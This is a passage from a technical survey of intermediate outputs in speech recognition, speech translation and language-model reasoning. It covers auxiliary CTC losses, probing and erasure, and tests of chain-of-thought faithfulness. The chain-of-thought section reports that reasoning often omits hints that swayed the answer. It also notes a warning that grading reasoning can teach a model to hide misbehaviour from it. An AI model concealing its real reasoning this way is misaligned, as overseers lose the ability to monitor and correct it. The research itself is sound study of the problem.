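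The table gives word error rates for an 18-layer Conformer trained on 100 hours of audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection. The rates are for LibriSpeech's easier ("clean") and harder ("other") test recordings.

| Training | Clean | Other |
|---|---|---|
| CTC at the last layer only | 9.08 | 23.68 |
| Self-conditioned CTC | 7.48 | 21.31 |
| + deletion | 7.38 | 20.72 |
| + insertion | 7.44 | 20.71 |
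| + substitution | 7.23 | 20.34 |

The gains are smaller than those from self-conditioning. Corrupting the converted draft by masking short stretches of it lowered the error on harder recordings to 20.87%, but masking the encoder's own features raised it to 26.16%. Nakagome and colleagues attribute the increase to lost information. That is consistent with the network carrying much of the necessary information along the bypass, but the experiment changed only the training and didn't test how a trained network reacts to a different draft.

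InterAug also makes the draft a less reliable guide to the final output, because the later layers learn to recover the right transcript from a wrong draft. If a person replaced a word in the draft, the final output of a network that had learned this well would still match the audio. That is desirable in a recognizer, whose draft and final output should both match the speech, but it would be a defect in a system where people correct the intermediate output to change the result.

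### Phones, languages and other lower targets

A middle layer can also predict something simpler than the final text. *Multitask Learning with Low-Level Auxiliary Tasks for Encoder-Decoder Based Speech Recognition* (Toshniwal, Tang and colleagues, 2017) presents this as a way to combine end-to-end training with a pipeline. Traditional recognizers identify phones, the individual sounds of speech, and then assemble them into words. Toshniwal and colleagues took phone labels from a pronunciation dictionary and labels for parts of phones from an older recognizer. Their network had a four-layer encoder and an attention decoder that output characters.

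On telephone conversations, the word error rate was 33.7% without auxiliary losses. A phone loss at layer 3 reduced it to 32.6%, while the same loss at layer 4, the top of the encoder, left it at 33.7%. Combining the phone loss at layer 3 with a loss at layer 2 on the labels for parts of phones gave the best result, 32.0%.

Krishna, Toshniwal and Livescu (2018), in *Hierarchical Multitask Learning for CTC-based Speech Recognition*, found a larger gain in a five-layer network that used CTC for phones at layer 3 and for pieces of words at the top. The word error rate fell from 27.7% to 24.7%. They also moved the phone loss from layer to layer and measured both error rates on development data, where the network without a phone loss had a word error rate of 25.5%.

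| Layer with the phone loss | Word error (%) | Phone error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 13.2 |

The best layer for the phone loss differed between recognizing words and recognizing phones, so an engineer who wants an accurate phone transcript to read may have to accept lower word accuracy. The best layer is also hard to predict. Earlier researchers had found that the first layer of a trained CTC recognizer was the most useful for identifying phones, but in this network it was the worst place for the phone loss.

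The advantage of placing the phone loss at a middle layer also depended on the amount of data. With a tenth of the 300 hours of training speech, the network failed to learn without a phone loss, and the loss worked as well at the top layer as lower down. With half the data, the best network with a phone loss nearly matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. The phone head helped the recognizer learn, but Krishna and colleagues removed it after training, so users could not read its phone predictions.

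Phone labels require a pronunciation dictionary, but other targets don't. *Alternate Intermediate Conditioning with Syllable-level and Character-level Targets for Japanese ASR* (2022) alternates between syllable and character predictions every three layers and feeds both into later layers.

In *Improving Massively Multilingual ASR with Auxiliary CTC Objectives*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) trained a recognizer for 102 languages with an attention decoder and intermediate losses at five layers. Layer 3 predicts the language, four higher layers predict draft transcripts, and the network feeds all five predictions into later layers. They reasoned that a language label is simpler to predict than a transcript, and that errors in very early transcripts could cause errors in the layers above. The character error rate was 13.9% without intermediate losses, 13.7% when all five layers predicted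 transcripts, and 13.3% when layer 3 predicted the language instead. Using a Conformer reduced it to 10.1%.

The effects on individual languages were mixed. Adding a language target to a Conformer that fed forward only transcripts lowered its accuracy in identifying Swedish from 95.3% to 75.9% and raised its character error rate in Swedish from 11.7% to 15.7%. This would be expected if wrong language labels misled the later layers. But for Umbundu, a language of Angola, identification accuracy fell from 91.7% to 60.0% while the character error rate improved from 23.7% to 22.4%. Misidentifying a language more often therefore doesn't necessarily make the transcripts worse.

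Sometimes the intermediate prediction is useful mainly for its own sake. In *A New Benchmark of Aphasia Speech Recognition and Detection*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained layer 6 of a recognizer to predict whether the speaker has aphasia, a disorder that impairs language. A majority vote over each speaker's sentences was right for 97.3% of speakers, compared with 96.2% for an earlier method that used correct human transcripts. The recognizer's word error rate hardly changed, from 22.2% to 22.1%, even though the later layers received the prediction.

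### CTC in recent recognizers

CTC and joint CTC-attention training were invented for recurrent networks and have outlasted them. *CR-CTC* (2024) lists both among the prominent methods of speech recognition, along with transducers, which extend CTC with a network that uses the preceding symbols.

CTC is also used to compress large pretrained speech models, which are accurate but take a lot of compute to run. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce a large model's predictions. CTC's spikes complicate this, because most frames are blank and a small model that copies every frame mostly learns to copy blanks. Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2025), in *Analyzing the Importance of Blank for CTC-Based Knowledge Distillation*, found that leaving out the blank frames doesn't always work without further adjustment, and explored other ways to select which blanks to keep.

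## How can one tell whether a network uses its own intermediate output?

A network can produce an accurate intermediate output without using it. Researchers test for this by changing the intermediate output and checking whether the final output changes. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and these experiments show that how much the answer depends on that reasoning varies widely with the task and the model. Grading the written steps makes them more accurate, but there is little evidence that it makes the model rely on them more.

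### Four separate claims

Suppose a network that recognizes birds also predicts whether the animal has wings. One could make four different claims about the wings prediction:

- It is accurate, meaning that it matches the correct labels.
- Its content is decodable, meaning that a newly trained classifier can recover it from a hidden layer.
- The final output depends on it, so changing the wings prediction changes the bird prediction.
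- The final output depends on nothing else, so no change to the photograph affects the bird prediction while the wings prediction stays the same.

An auxiliary loss trains the network only to make its intermediate prediction accurate, which also makes the prediction's content decodable. A bottleneck guarantees by design that the network uses the prediction, although leakage is still possible.

A toy model shows how an accurate prediction can have little effect:

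$$y = 0.1\,c + 0.9\,r$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the network predicts wings and 0 if it doesn't. The residual $r$ is 1 if everything else in the hidden layer indicates a bird, and 0 otherwise. The network answers "bird" when its score $y$ is above 0.5. When $c$ and $r$ are both 1, flipping $c$ to 0 lowers the score only from 1 to 0.9, and the answer is still "bird". Flipping $r$ instead lowers the score to 0.1 and changes the answer. Yet the network can seem to rely on wings if we only compare average scores. Suppose that $c$ is always correct, that half of the photographs show wings, and that $r$ agrees with $c$ in 98% of each half. The average score is then 0.96 higher for photographs with wings than for those without.

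Better training on the same data may not fix this. If $c$ and $r$ agreed on every training example, $y = a\,c + (1-a)\,r$ would give the same training outputs, and therefore the same main loss, for any $a$. The auxiliary loss on $c$ doesn't depend on $a$ either.

### Tests of dependence

The table shows two tests on three toy networks, starting from $c = r = 1$. The wings prediction is equally accurate in all three.

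| Network | Drop in $y$ without $c$ | Drop in $y$ without $r$ | Shapley value of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1c + 0.9r$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $0.9c + 0.1r$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $\max(c, r)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A removal test sets the intermediate output to zero or to its average. The test can miss a dependence when the network has a backup, as in the last row, where either value is enough on its own. Retraining the network after the removal tests whether some network could work without the intermediate output, rather than whether the original network uses it.

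Input attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. An input's Shapley value, for example, is the average change in the output from adding that input, taken over every order in which the inputs can be added. It detects the backup in the last row, but the number of input combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Attribution to the pixels of a photograph is also weak evidence about the route information takes through the network. The bird and wings predictions may both depend on the pixels around a wing, even if the bird prediction gets that information through a bypass.

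Corruption replaces the intermediate output with noise or errors, as *Listening or Reading?* did with transcripts. If the final output gets worse, it depends on the intermediate output in some way, but the noise may have disrupted the computation in ways unrelated to the label's meaning. An intervention is more specific because the experimenter predicts which new answer the changed value should produce. To test whether the final output depends on anything else, the experimenter holds the intermediate output fixed and changes the rest.

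All these tests can create inputs that the network never saw in training. In the toy model, wings with a residual of 0 occur in only 1% of the photographs. If they never occurred, training would not have determined the network's response to them. An unchanged answer might then mean that the network ignores the concept or treats the contradiction as an error. A changed answer might only mean that the unfamiliar input disrupted the network.

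### Probing and erasure

A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden layer of a finished network, so it tests only whether information is decodable. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, added a removal step. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, and removed the directions the probe used from the hidden vectors. For a single direction $w$, this means

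$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict hidden words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) | Words correct before (%) | After erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
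|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 84.4 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Name of a person, place, etc. | 90.7 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 | 11.4 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Probes identified parts of speech and phrase starts about equally well, but erasing part-of-speech information lowered performance by 24 points, while erasing phrase-start information lowered it by less than one. The result for grammatical relations is uninformative because random removal did as much damage.

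Erasure removes only what a linear classifier can find, and it may also remove other features that correlate with the property. To check for the second problem, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but not for grammatical relations. An erasure result also applies only to the layer tested. Phrase boundaries mattered more in the middle layers, and later layers could sometimes rebuild a property erased from an earlier one.

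### Neural module networks

A neural module network answers a question by running a program made of small networks. For "All the dogs are black", the program is meant to find the dogs, filter them for black ones, count both groups and compare the counts. Training on final answers alone doesn't make each module do what its name suggests, so the program may not explain how the network reached its answer.

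Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked whether a network's modules select the right parts of an image. They used NLVR2, a task in which a network judges whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. Annotators drew the boxes that each module should select in 536 examples. The paper's "faithfulness" score is F1, which combines the share of the modules' boxes that match the annotators' with the share of the annotators' boxes that the modules selected. A basic network scored only 0.11, although 71.2% of its answers were correct. The best possible score was 0.89, because the network had to choose from boxes proposed by an object detector.

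Part of the problem was that the counting module received image features along with the boxes' probabilities, so it could do some of the finding and filtering itself. In one example, the "find" module gave meaningless probabilities but the count was still correct. Information also leaked through the word vectors. In "red car", the vector for "car" also contains information about "red", so the module for finding cars could select only red ones, leaving nothing for the color filter to remove.

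Subramanian and colleagues replaced the counting module with simpler ones that took only the boxes and their probabilities as input, and removed the surrounding words from each module's input. They also pretrained the "find" and "filter" modules with an auxiliary loss on labeled boxes from another dataset.

| Network | Answers correct (%) | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting module with image features | 71.2 | 0.11 |
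| Counts by adding up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Counts while allowing for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| + auxiliary loss in pretraining | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| + surrounding words hidden | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The auxiliary loss alone raised the F1 by 0.08 without lowering accuracy. Most of the total gain came from blocking the paths that bypass the modules.

On DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages, the measure was the cross-entropy between each module's output and the passage spans annotators marked, so lower is better. Auxiliary supervision of the modules for finding numbers and dates improved the cross-entropy from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score also rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. In a version trained without example programs, deleting a module that could answer directly from the text improved the cross-entropy from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5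 to 60.8. That module let the network bypass the other modules, and it helped with questions they couldn't express.

These scores measure whether the modules' outputs are accurate, not whether the answer depends on them. More accurate modules helped the network generalize in one experiment on DROP. When trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, the network scored 78.3 with auxiliary supervision and 32.3 without it. On NLVR2, however, the network with the least accurate modules tended to generalize best.

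### Grading the steps of written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This reasoning is an intermediate output that the model can bypass, because it can still read the question when it writes the answer. Outcome-based training grades only the final answer, while process-based training also grades the reasoning steps.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school math. One model learned to imitate solutions written by people, which supervises every step. Another learned from its own solutions, keeping those with correct final answers. The two models gave wrong answers about equally often (22.3% and 23.5%). But among solutions with correct answers, 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's contained a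 wrong step, such as the statement that there are "2 days in a day". These last two figures are rough because human raters disagreed a good deal about the steps.

Step grades can also train a reward model, a separate network that scores solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition math problems. Their reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, so ten steps at 0.9 each score 0.35. When the model chose the highest-scoring of many solutions, the choice was correct for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and math exams, it was correct for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

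These results show that step grades help to find correct solutions, but not that the answers depend on the steps. Lightman and colleagues didn't use the step grades to train the model that wrote the solutions. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested dependence directly in a model with 175 billion parameters. They changed its reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions in four ways:

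- They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of periods.
- They had another model reword part of the reasoning without seeing the question.

The table gives results for four of the question sets. The "cut" and "mistake" columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake.

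| Questions | Correct without reasoning (%) | Correct with reasoning (%) | Cut | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams (MMLU) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended heavily on its reasoning in algebra and hardly at all on easy science questions, which it could answer directly. On logic questions, its answers depended on the reasoning even though the reasoning barely improved them, so dependence on reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning is useful.

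Replacing the reasoning with periods gave no better accuracy than leaving it out, which suggests that the benefit of reasoning doesn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. But long rows of periods are unusual text, and a model trained to use them might behave differently. Rewording the steps changed accuracy very little, so the model probably wasn't encoding useful information in its choice of words.

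Larger models often depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model could more often answer confidently without reasoning.

In the mistake test, the answer may stay the same because the model ignored the intermediate step or because it detected and corrected the mistake.

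### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Another test checks whether the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. The experimenter adds a hint about the answer to the question, keeps only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and counts how often the reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned it in only 1% to 20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). The same paper cites a later evaluation of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and varied more with training method than with size.

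If a model's reasoning leaves out a hint that affected its answer, the written steps may still have affected the answer too, since the hint could have led the model to write different steps that then determined it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. To check this, it replaces the reasoning with three dots in cases where the hint goes unmentioned and looks for a change in the answer.

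### Measurements from 2026

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk, et al., 2026) uses tasks where a fixed rule gives the answer from an intermediate structure. In one task, a model marks each item of a chemistry rubric true or false, and the weighted sum of the items is the student's grade. If someone flips an item, only one new grade is correct. The paper measures how often a model's answer matches its own structure before an edit, and how often it matches both before and after.

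Across 12 models, the average gap between these two rates was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. In fact-checking, for example, the answers matched about 72% of the time before the edit and 49% of the time both before and after it. Ordinary error could explain some of the gap. A model that always used the rubric but randomly added it up wrongly 20% of the time would match 80% of the time before the edit and 64% of the time both before and after it.

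Random error can't explain the largest gaps. When the largest Qwen3 model predicted the output of short programs, its answer matched its own written trace 74% of the time before an edit to the trace, but matched both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. If errors were independent and equally likely after the edit, the answer would have matched both times in about 55% of cases. The gap is probably this large because the model could compute the output directly from the program. Similarly, the models could usually check facts without the intermediate structure.

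Somov and colleagues also had models pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule. This reduced the gap to under 3 points for most of the eight models tested. But the tool receives only the structure, which makes the structure a bottleneck. The result shows that the models can usually copy an edited structure, but not that they would use it without the tool.

The models may also have treated an edit as a mistake in the prompt. Telling them to prioritize the structure over the original input had mixed results. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the strongest instruction raised the rate of matching both times from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking.

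Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, intervened on hidden layers instead of text. Their models followed chains of two to six invented facts, writing down each intermediate name. The researchers reran a model with one fact changed, copied the hidden values from the step where it wrote the new name, and inserted them at the same step of the original run. They counted the step as used only if the final answer changed to the one the new name implied.

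In Qwen3-4B, this happened for 76.9% of the steps, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the values at random positions. When they edited the written name instead, the answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases. They conclude that text editing overstates dependence, but the 76.9% figure could instead be an underestimate, because their method changes the hidden values at a single layer and leaves the original name in the text.

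The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used 54.8% of its steps, and the share fell from 68% with two facts to 30% with six. The larger model stayed between 75% and 79%. Lanham and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, but the two results are compatible because a model depends most on its steps when it is capable enough to use them but can't easily do without them.

### More used, or only better looking?

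Training only on final answers can make reasoning worse. In *GRACE* (2026), it improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers but lowered one judge's faithfulness score for the model from 67.7 to 63.6. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, adding a reward for faithful steps raised both scores compared with rewarding answers alone. In *FaithRL* (2026), a step-level reward raised the share of steps supported by the evidence from 51.4% to 82.5%.

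Both papers measure the quality of the text, but a step can follow from the evidence and still have no effect on the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that reads only the text can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification invented afterwards. Grading the reasoning can even make it less informative. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) warns that grading can teach a model to leave its misbehavior out of its reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

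In the toy model, grading the steps improves $c$ but gives no reason to increase its weight. Increasing the weight requires training cases where $c$ and $r$ disagree and the correct output follows $c$. Somov and colleagues tried this by training models to prefer answers that followed an edited structure. In chemistry grading, the rate at which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched both times rose from 52% to 73%. In fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but the rate of matching both times stayed near 30%.

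Another approach is to reward dependence itself. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, shuffled the lines of a model's reasoning and measured how much less likely its answer became:

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}_j)$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given the question and the original reasoning $s$, and $\tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_M$ are shuffled versions of $s$. Correct solutions received a larger reward when $F$ was higher. They chose shuffling because cutting the reasoning or adding mistakes also changes the content of the steps, and they found that rewards based on cuts or added mistakes discouraged exploration and self-correction.

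On unfamiliar logic problems and games, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.8%, compared with 41.8% when only the answer earned a reward. Two rewards based on cutting the reasoning gave 34.2%, below the untrained model's 37.0%. The reasoning also acknowledged influential hints in 34.0% of cases, compared with 20.2% for the best of the other methods.

This is better evidence of a change in dependence than a judge's rating of the text, but it is still indirect. Yu and colleagues compute $F$ with a frozen copy of the original model, so the reward measures how much that copy relies on the order of the steps, rather than how much the trained model does. Shuffled reasoning is also unusual text. Even after this training, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint about two-thirds of the time.

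## When a speech system must produce a transcript, does its final output depend on it?

A speech translator that writes a transcript before translating usually depends on it heavily, even if the translation stage can also use the audio. In one such translator, tested in 2025, almost none of the translation could be traced directly to the audio. The system therefore carried transcription errors into the translation and made little use of tone of voice. Training it with some deliberately wrong transcripts made it much more robust. Systems that interpret spoken commands also benefit from a transcript, but they sometimes get part of a command right even when the transcript is wrong.

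### What the translation stage receives

The table compares four designs. Its last column gives the effect on the translation if someone corrects the transcript before translation starts.

| Design | What the translation stage receives | Effect of a corrected transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | the text of the transcript | the translation is based on the corrected text |
| Side head | the encoded audio | none |
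| Two-pass model | the transcript decoder's hidden states, sometimes with the encoded audio | the correction changes the hidden states, and through them the translation |
| Transcript-first language model | the text of the transcript and the audio | depends on how much the model relies on the transcript |

The network of Weiss and colleagues produces its transcript with a side head. In one telephone call, its two decoders attended to the same stretch of audio, and one wrote *vive aqui* while the other wrote "living here", but neither received the other's words. A side head's transcript can therefore be wrong even when the translation is roughly right. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, a speaker says that advanced civilization "is based on advances in energy". The side head transcribed this as "it dances in in energy", while the German translation means that civilization is based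 on energy.

A better transcript could greatly improve a cascade's translations. The text translator in Weiss and colleagues' cascade scored 57.9 BLEU with correct human transcripts and 45.5 with the recognizer's output. Recognizers and text translators have both improved since then, and *Hearing to Translate* (2025) notes that cascades again beat direct translation in most recent evaluation campaigns.

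### Searching for a better transcript

Dalmia, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Searchable Hidden Intermediates for End-to-End Models of Decomposable Sequence Tasks*, built a two-pass model in which a better transcript also improves the translation. Let $x$ be the audio and $s_l$ the transcript's word (or piece of a word) at position $l$. The first decoder computes

$$h^E = \text{Encoder}(x), \qquad h_l = \text{Decoder}(h^E, s_{1:l-1}), \qquad P(s_l) = \text{softmax}(W h_l)$$

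The translation stage receives the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_L$ instead of the words. Because these states vary smoothly, the translation loss can train the whole network. Each state also depends on the words chosen before it, so better word choices produce better states.

The model chooses the words by beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts at each step instead of only the most likely one. Suppose the first word is *la* with probability 0.6 or *las* with probability 0.4, and the best next word has probability 0.5 after *la* but 0.9 after *las*. A greedy decoder chooses *la* and ends with a two-word sequence of probability 0.30. A beam of two keeps both first words, so it finds the more likely sequence, which starts with *las* and has probability 0.36. The model then passes on the hidden states of the winning transcript.

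Translation improved as the beam size grew from 1 to 16, with little further gain after 10. A language model trained on Spanish transcripts, or the CTC head from training, can also rescore the search's candidates, using the same kind of weighted score that Hori and colleagues used to combine CTC and attention.

The table gives BLEU scores on two sets of Spanish telephone calls, Fisher and CallHome. The side-head model used the same search settings for its translations as the two-pass models.

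| Model | Fisher | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 50.7 | 19.2 |
| Side head | 49.5 | 18.2 |
| Two-pass | 52.6 | 20.1 |
| Two-pass, rescored transcripts | 53.7 | 20.8 |
| Two-pass, direct link to the audio | 54.1 | 21.4 |
| Two-pass, link and rescoring | 55.0 | 21.5 |

On development data, rescoring with the language model raised the translation score from 52.7 to 53.2, even though the overall word error rate stayed at 22.6%. It reduced substituted and missing words, which presumably hurt a translation more than extra words do.

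Rescoring helped more on unfamiliar speech. When Dalmia and colleagues tested the model on sentences read aloud, a language model suited to that material reduced the word error rate from 46.8% to 36.7% and raised the translation score from 11.8 to 14.4. Rescoring can't improve a side-head model's translations, because the translation decoder never receives the search result.

Dalmia and colleagues also intervened on the transcript by giving the first decoder the correct one. The translation score rose from 52.7 to 64.9 in the model without a direct link to the audio, and from 54.6 to 66.6 in the model with one. The gains are almost equal, so adding the link hardly reduced the model's dependence on the transcript.

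### What the hidden states add to the words

The hidden states can contain more information than the transcript. The decoder computes each state from the encoded audio, so two recordings with the same transcript can produce different states. A state also determines the probability of every possible word. If the decoder gives "replay" 0.55 and "replace" 0.45, the transcript contains only "replay", but the translation stage can still recover "replace" from the state.

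The state at position $l$ depends on the words before that position but not on the word chosen there, so replacing a word in the transcript changes only the later states. The word is therefore only an approximate label for the vector that the translation stage receives.

The direct link lets even more information bypass the transcript. In one call, the speaker says *pero tiene muchas cosas muy bonitas*, which the human translator rendered as "but there are many beautiful things". Both versions of the model transcribed *tiene* as the plural *tienen*. The version without the link translated the sentence as "but they have a lot of nice things". The version with the link produced "but there are many very beautiful things", which is correct despite the error in the transcript.

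This kind of recovery matters most when recognition is poor. For recordings with word error rates from 40% to 80%, the two-pass model without the link translated worse than the side-head model, and adding the link reduced this disadvantage. For recordings with lower error rates, the two-pass model was better even without the link.

### Language models that transcribe first

A speech language model can write the transcript and the translation as one continuous text. In 2020, Sperber and colleagues tried an early version with a single decoder that wrote one after the other. Human raters gave its outputs 2.88 out of 4 for consistency, compared with 3.17 for a two-pass model without a direct link to the audio. In that single decoder, the transcript could affect the translation only through a running state that the network updated after every word. Current language models use attention, which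 gives each new word direct access to every earlier one.

Writing the transcript first lets a speech translation model benefit from data that is more plentiful than translated speech. In *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs*, Pareras, Gállego and colleagues (2025) trained a model on text translations, about 55,000 hours of transcribed speech and only about 2,200 hours of translated speech. The transcript-first version beat direct translation by about 5 BLEU points and by about 7 points on xCOMET, which predicts human judgments of a translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

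They then added artificial training examples by machine-translating the transcripts of existing recordings. Direct translation kept improving as they added more. The transcript-first version peaked with 20% of the new data and then declined, though its peak was still higher than the best direct result. Its recognition errors were also lowest at 20% and rose afterwards, which suggests that the translations depended on the transcripts.

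Recognition got worse even though the data contained more transcripts. Each recording appeared once for each target language, always with the same transcript. Pareras and colleagues suspected that this repetition was harmful. Recognition errors rose by up to 13% in relative terms when they trained on the repeated transcripts, and by up to 7.4% when they left them out of the loss.

### How much of the audio is used?

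The same Barcelona group tested dependence on the transcript more directly. In *Listening or Reading?*, Romero-Díaz and colleagues took SalamandraTA, a text translation model with 7 billion parameters, and added 500 new tokens that represent short pieces of speech. They trained it to translate English speech into six European languages, using more than 10,000 hours of transcribed speech, about 500 hours of translated speech and some text translations. They compared three versions:

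- The basic version always wrote a transcript before translating speech.
- The mixed version translated directly, without a transcript, in 75% of its speech translation examples.
- The noisy version saw a partly wrong transcript in 25% of the examples. Training left those transcripts out of the loss, so the model wouldn't learn to write them.

They ran each version in two modes. In transcript-first mode, the model could still use the audio while translating. In cascade mode, the same model translated its own transcript without the audio. Any difference between the modes must therefore come from access to the audio, not from a better recognizer or translator.

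The first test used attribution to estimate how much the speech, the transcript and the words already translated each contributed to the output. The speech's share was only 0.023 in the basic version, 0.035 in the mixed version and 0.051 in the noisy version.

These shares may understate the role of the audio. The model has access to the speech when it computes its hidden vectors for the transcript, so those vectors could carry tone or uncertainty that is then counted as the transcript's contribution. Two further tests don't depend on this method of attribution.

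In the second test, Romero-Díaz and colleagues replaced a stretch of the correct transcript with unrelated but grammatical words and left the audio unchanged. For example, "The crust is about 70 km thick" became "The sun shines about 70 km thick". As the share of replaced words rose to 30%, the basic version's translations got worse at almost the same rate in both modes. The mixed version was slightly more robust. The noisy version's translations hardly got worse in transcript-first mode, so that version must have recovered the missing content from the audio.

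The third test used ContraProst, a set of recording pairs that differ only in prosody, such as emphasis and pauses, but need different translations. A model succeeds on a pair if each of its translations fits its own recording better than the other one. Ties count as half, so even a cascade scores some points. The table gives average ContraProst scores for German and Spanish, and average xCOMET scores on ordinary sentences for all six languages.

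| Version | Prosody, cascade | Prosody, transcript-first | Quality, cascade | Quality, transcript-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 15.33 | 16.62 | 87.03 | 86.72 |
| Mixed | 15.37 | 16.67 | 89.01 | 89.02 |
| Noisy | 15.42 | 17.65 | 87.47 | 87.84 |

Access to the audio raised the basic version's prosody score by only 1.3 points. Noisy training increased the gain to 2.2, so even the noisy version failed on most pairs. The mixed version translated ordinary sentences best but gained nothing in prosody, so better translations don't imply more use of the audio.

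The basic version therefore relies heavily on its transcript, even though it could translate directly from the audio. This is probably because the model could already translate text well before it learned to process speech, and the transcripts it saw in training were usually right. Translating from the transcript was therefore easier than from the audio and gave nearly the same results. In noisy training, by contrast, the transcript sometimes disagrees with the audio, and the correct translation matches the audio.

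The same training makes the transcript a less reliable guide to the final output, as with corrupted drafts in speech recognition. In the basic version, a reader who spots an error in the transcript can expect a matching error in the translation, but in the noisy version the translation may still be right.

### Commands, intents and names

A system that handles spoken commands has to identify the intent, such as setting an alarm, and the arguments, such as the time. In *From Audio to Semantics*, Haghani, Narayanan and colleagues (2018) trained several networks on 24 million commands to Google Home devices. The table gives the F1 score for intents and the word error rates for arguments and for whole transcripts.

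| Network | Intent F1 | Argument errors (%) | Transcript errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio to command, no transcript | 94.2 | 18.2 | – |
| Transcript on a side head | 95.8 | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| Transcript first, with access to audio | 95.7 | 14.9 | 5.5 |
| Two stages, trained separately | 95.1 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| Two stages, trained jointly on likeliest letters | 95.4 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Two stages, trained jointly on sampled letters | 95.2 | 12.3 | 6.0 |

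The side head improved both intents and arguments through its effect on the shared encoder, although the command decoder never received the transcript.

The network with the fewest argument errors had the most transcript errors. This is possible because many words in a command don't affect its arguments. In "Set an alarm at two o'clock", the network can miss "an" but must recognize "two". During joint training, the first stage passed on letters sampled from its predicted probabilities, so the second stage sometimes received plausible mistakes. The second stage probably learned from these to tolerate recognition errors, much as the speech translator did from wrong transcripts.

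A further test suggests that most of the gain came from the second stage. Haghani and colleagues used fixed grammar rules to extract the arguments from each network's transcript. The sampled version had an error rate of 11.3% and the separately trained one 11.9%, a much smaller difference than in the table. The same rules, applied to human transcripts, had produced the correct answers for training and testing, so tone of voice couldn't affect those answers and the task favored networks that used text.

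Later systems replaced the text between the stages with hidden states. *Speech To Semantics* (2020) reports that this change, together with joint training, improved intent and argument scores by at least 2.7% in relative terms. Joint training also reduced transcription errors by 3.8%.

*Token-level Sequence Labeling for Spoken Language Understanding using Compositional End-to-End Models* (Arora, Dalmia and colleagues, 2022) applied the two-pass design to labeling names, places and times in speech. On SLURP, a collection of spoken commands, a cascade scored 73.3 and a network that produced labels directly from speech scored 77.1. The two-pass network scored 77.7 without a direct link to the audio and 78.0 with one.

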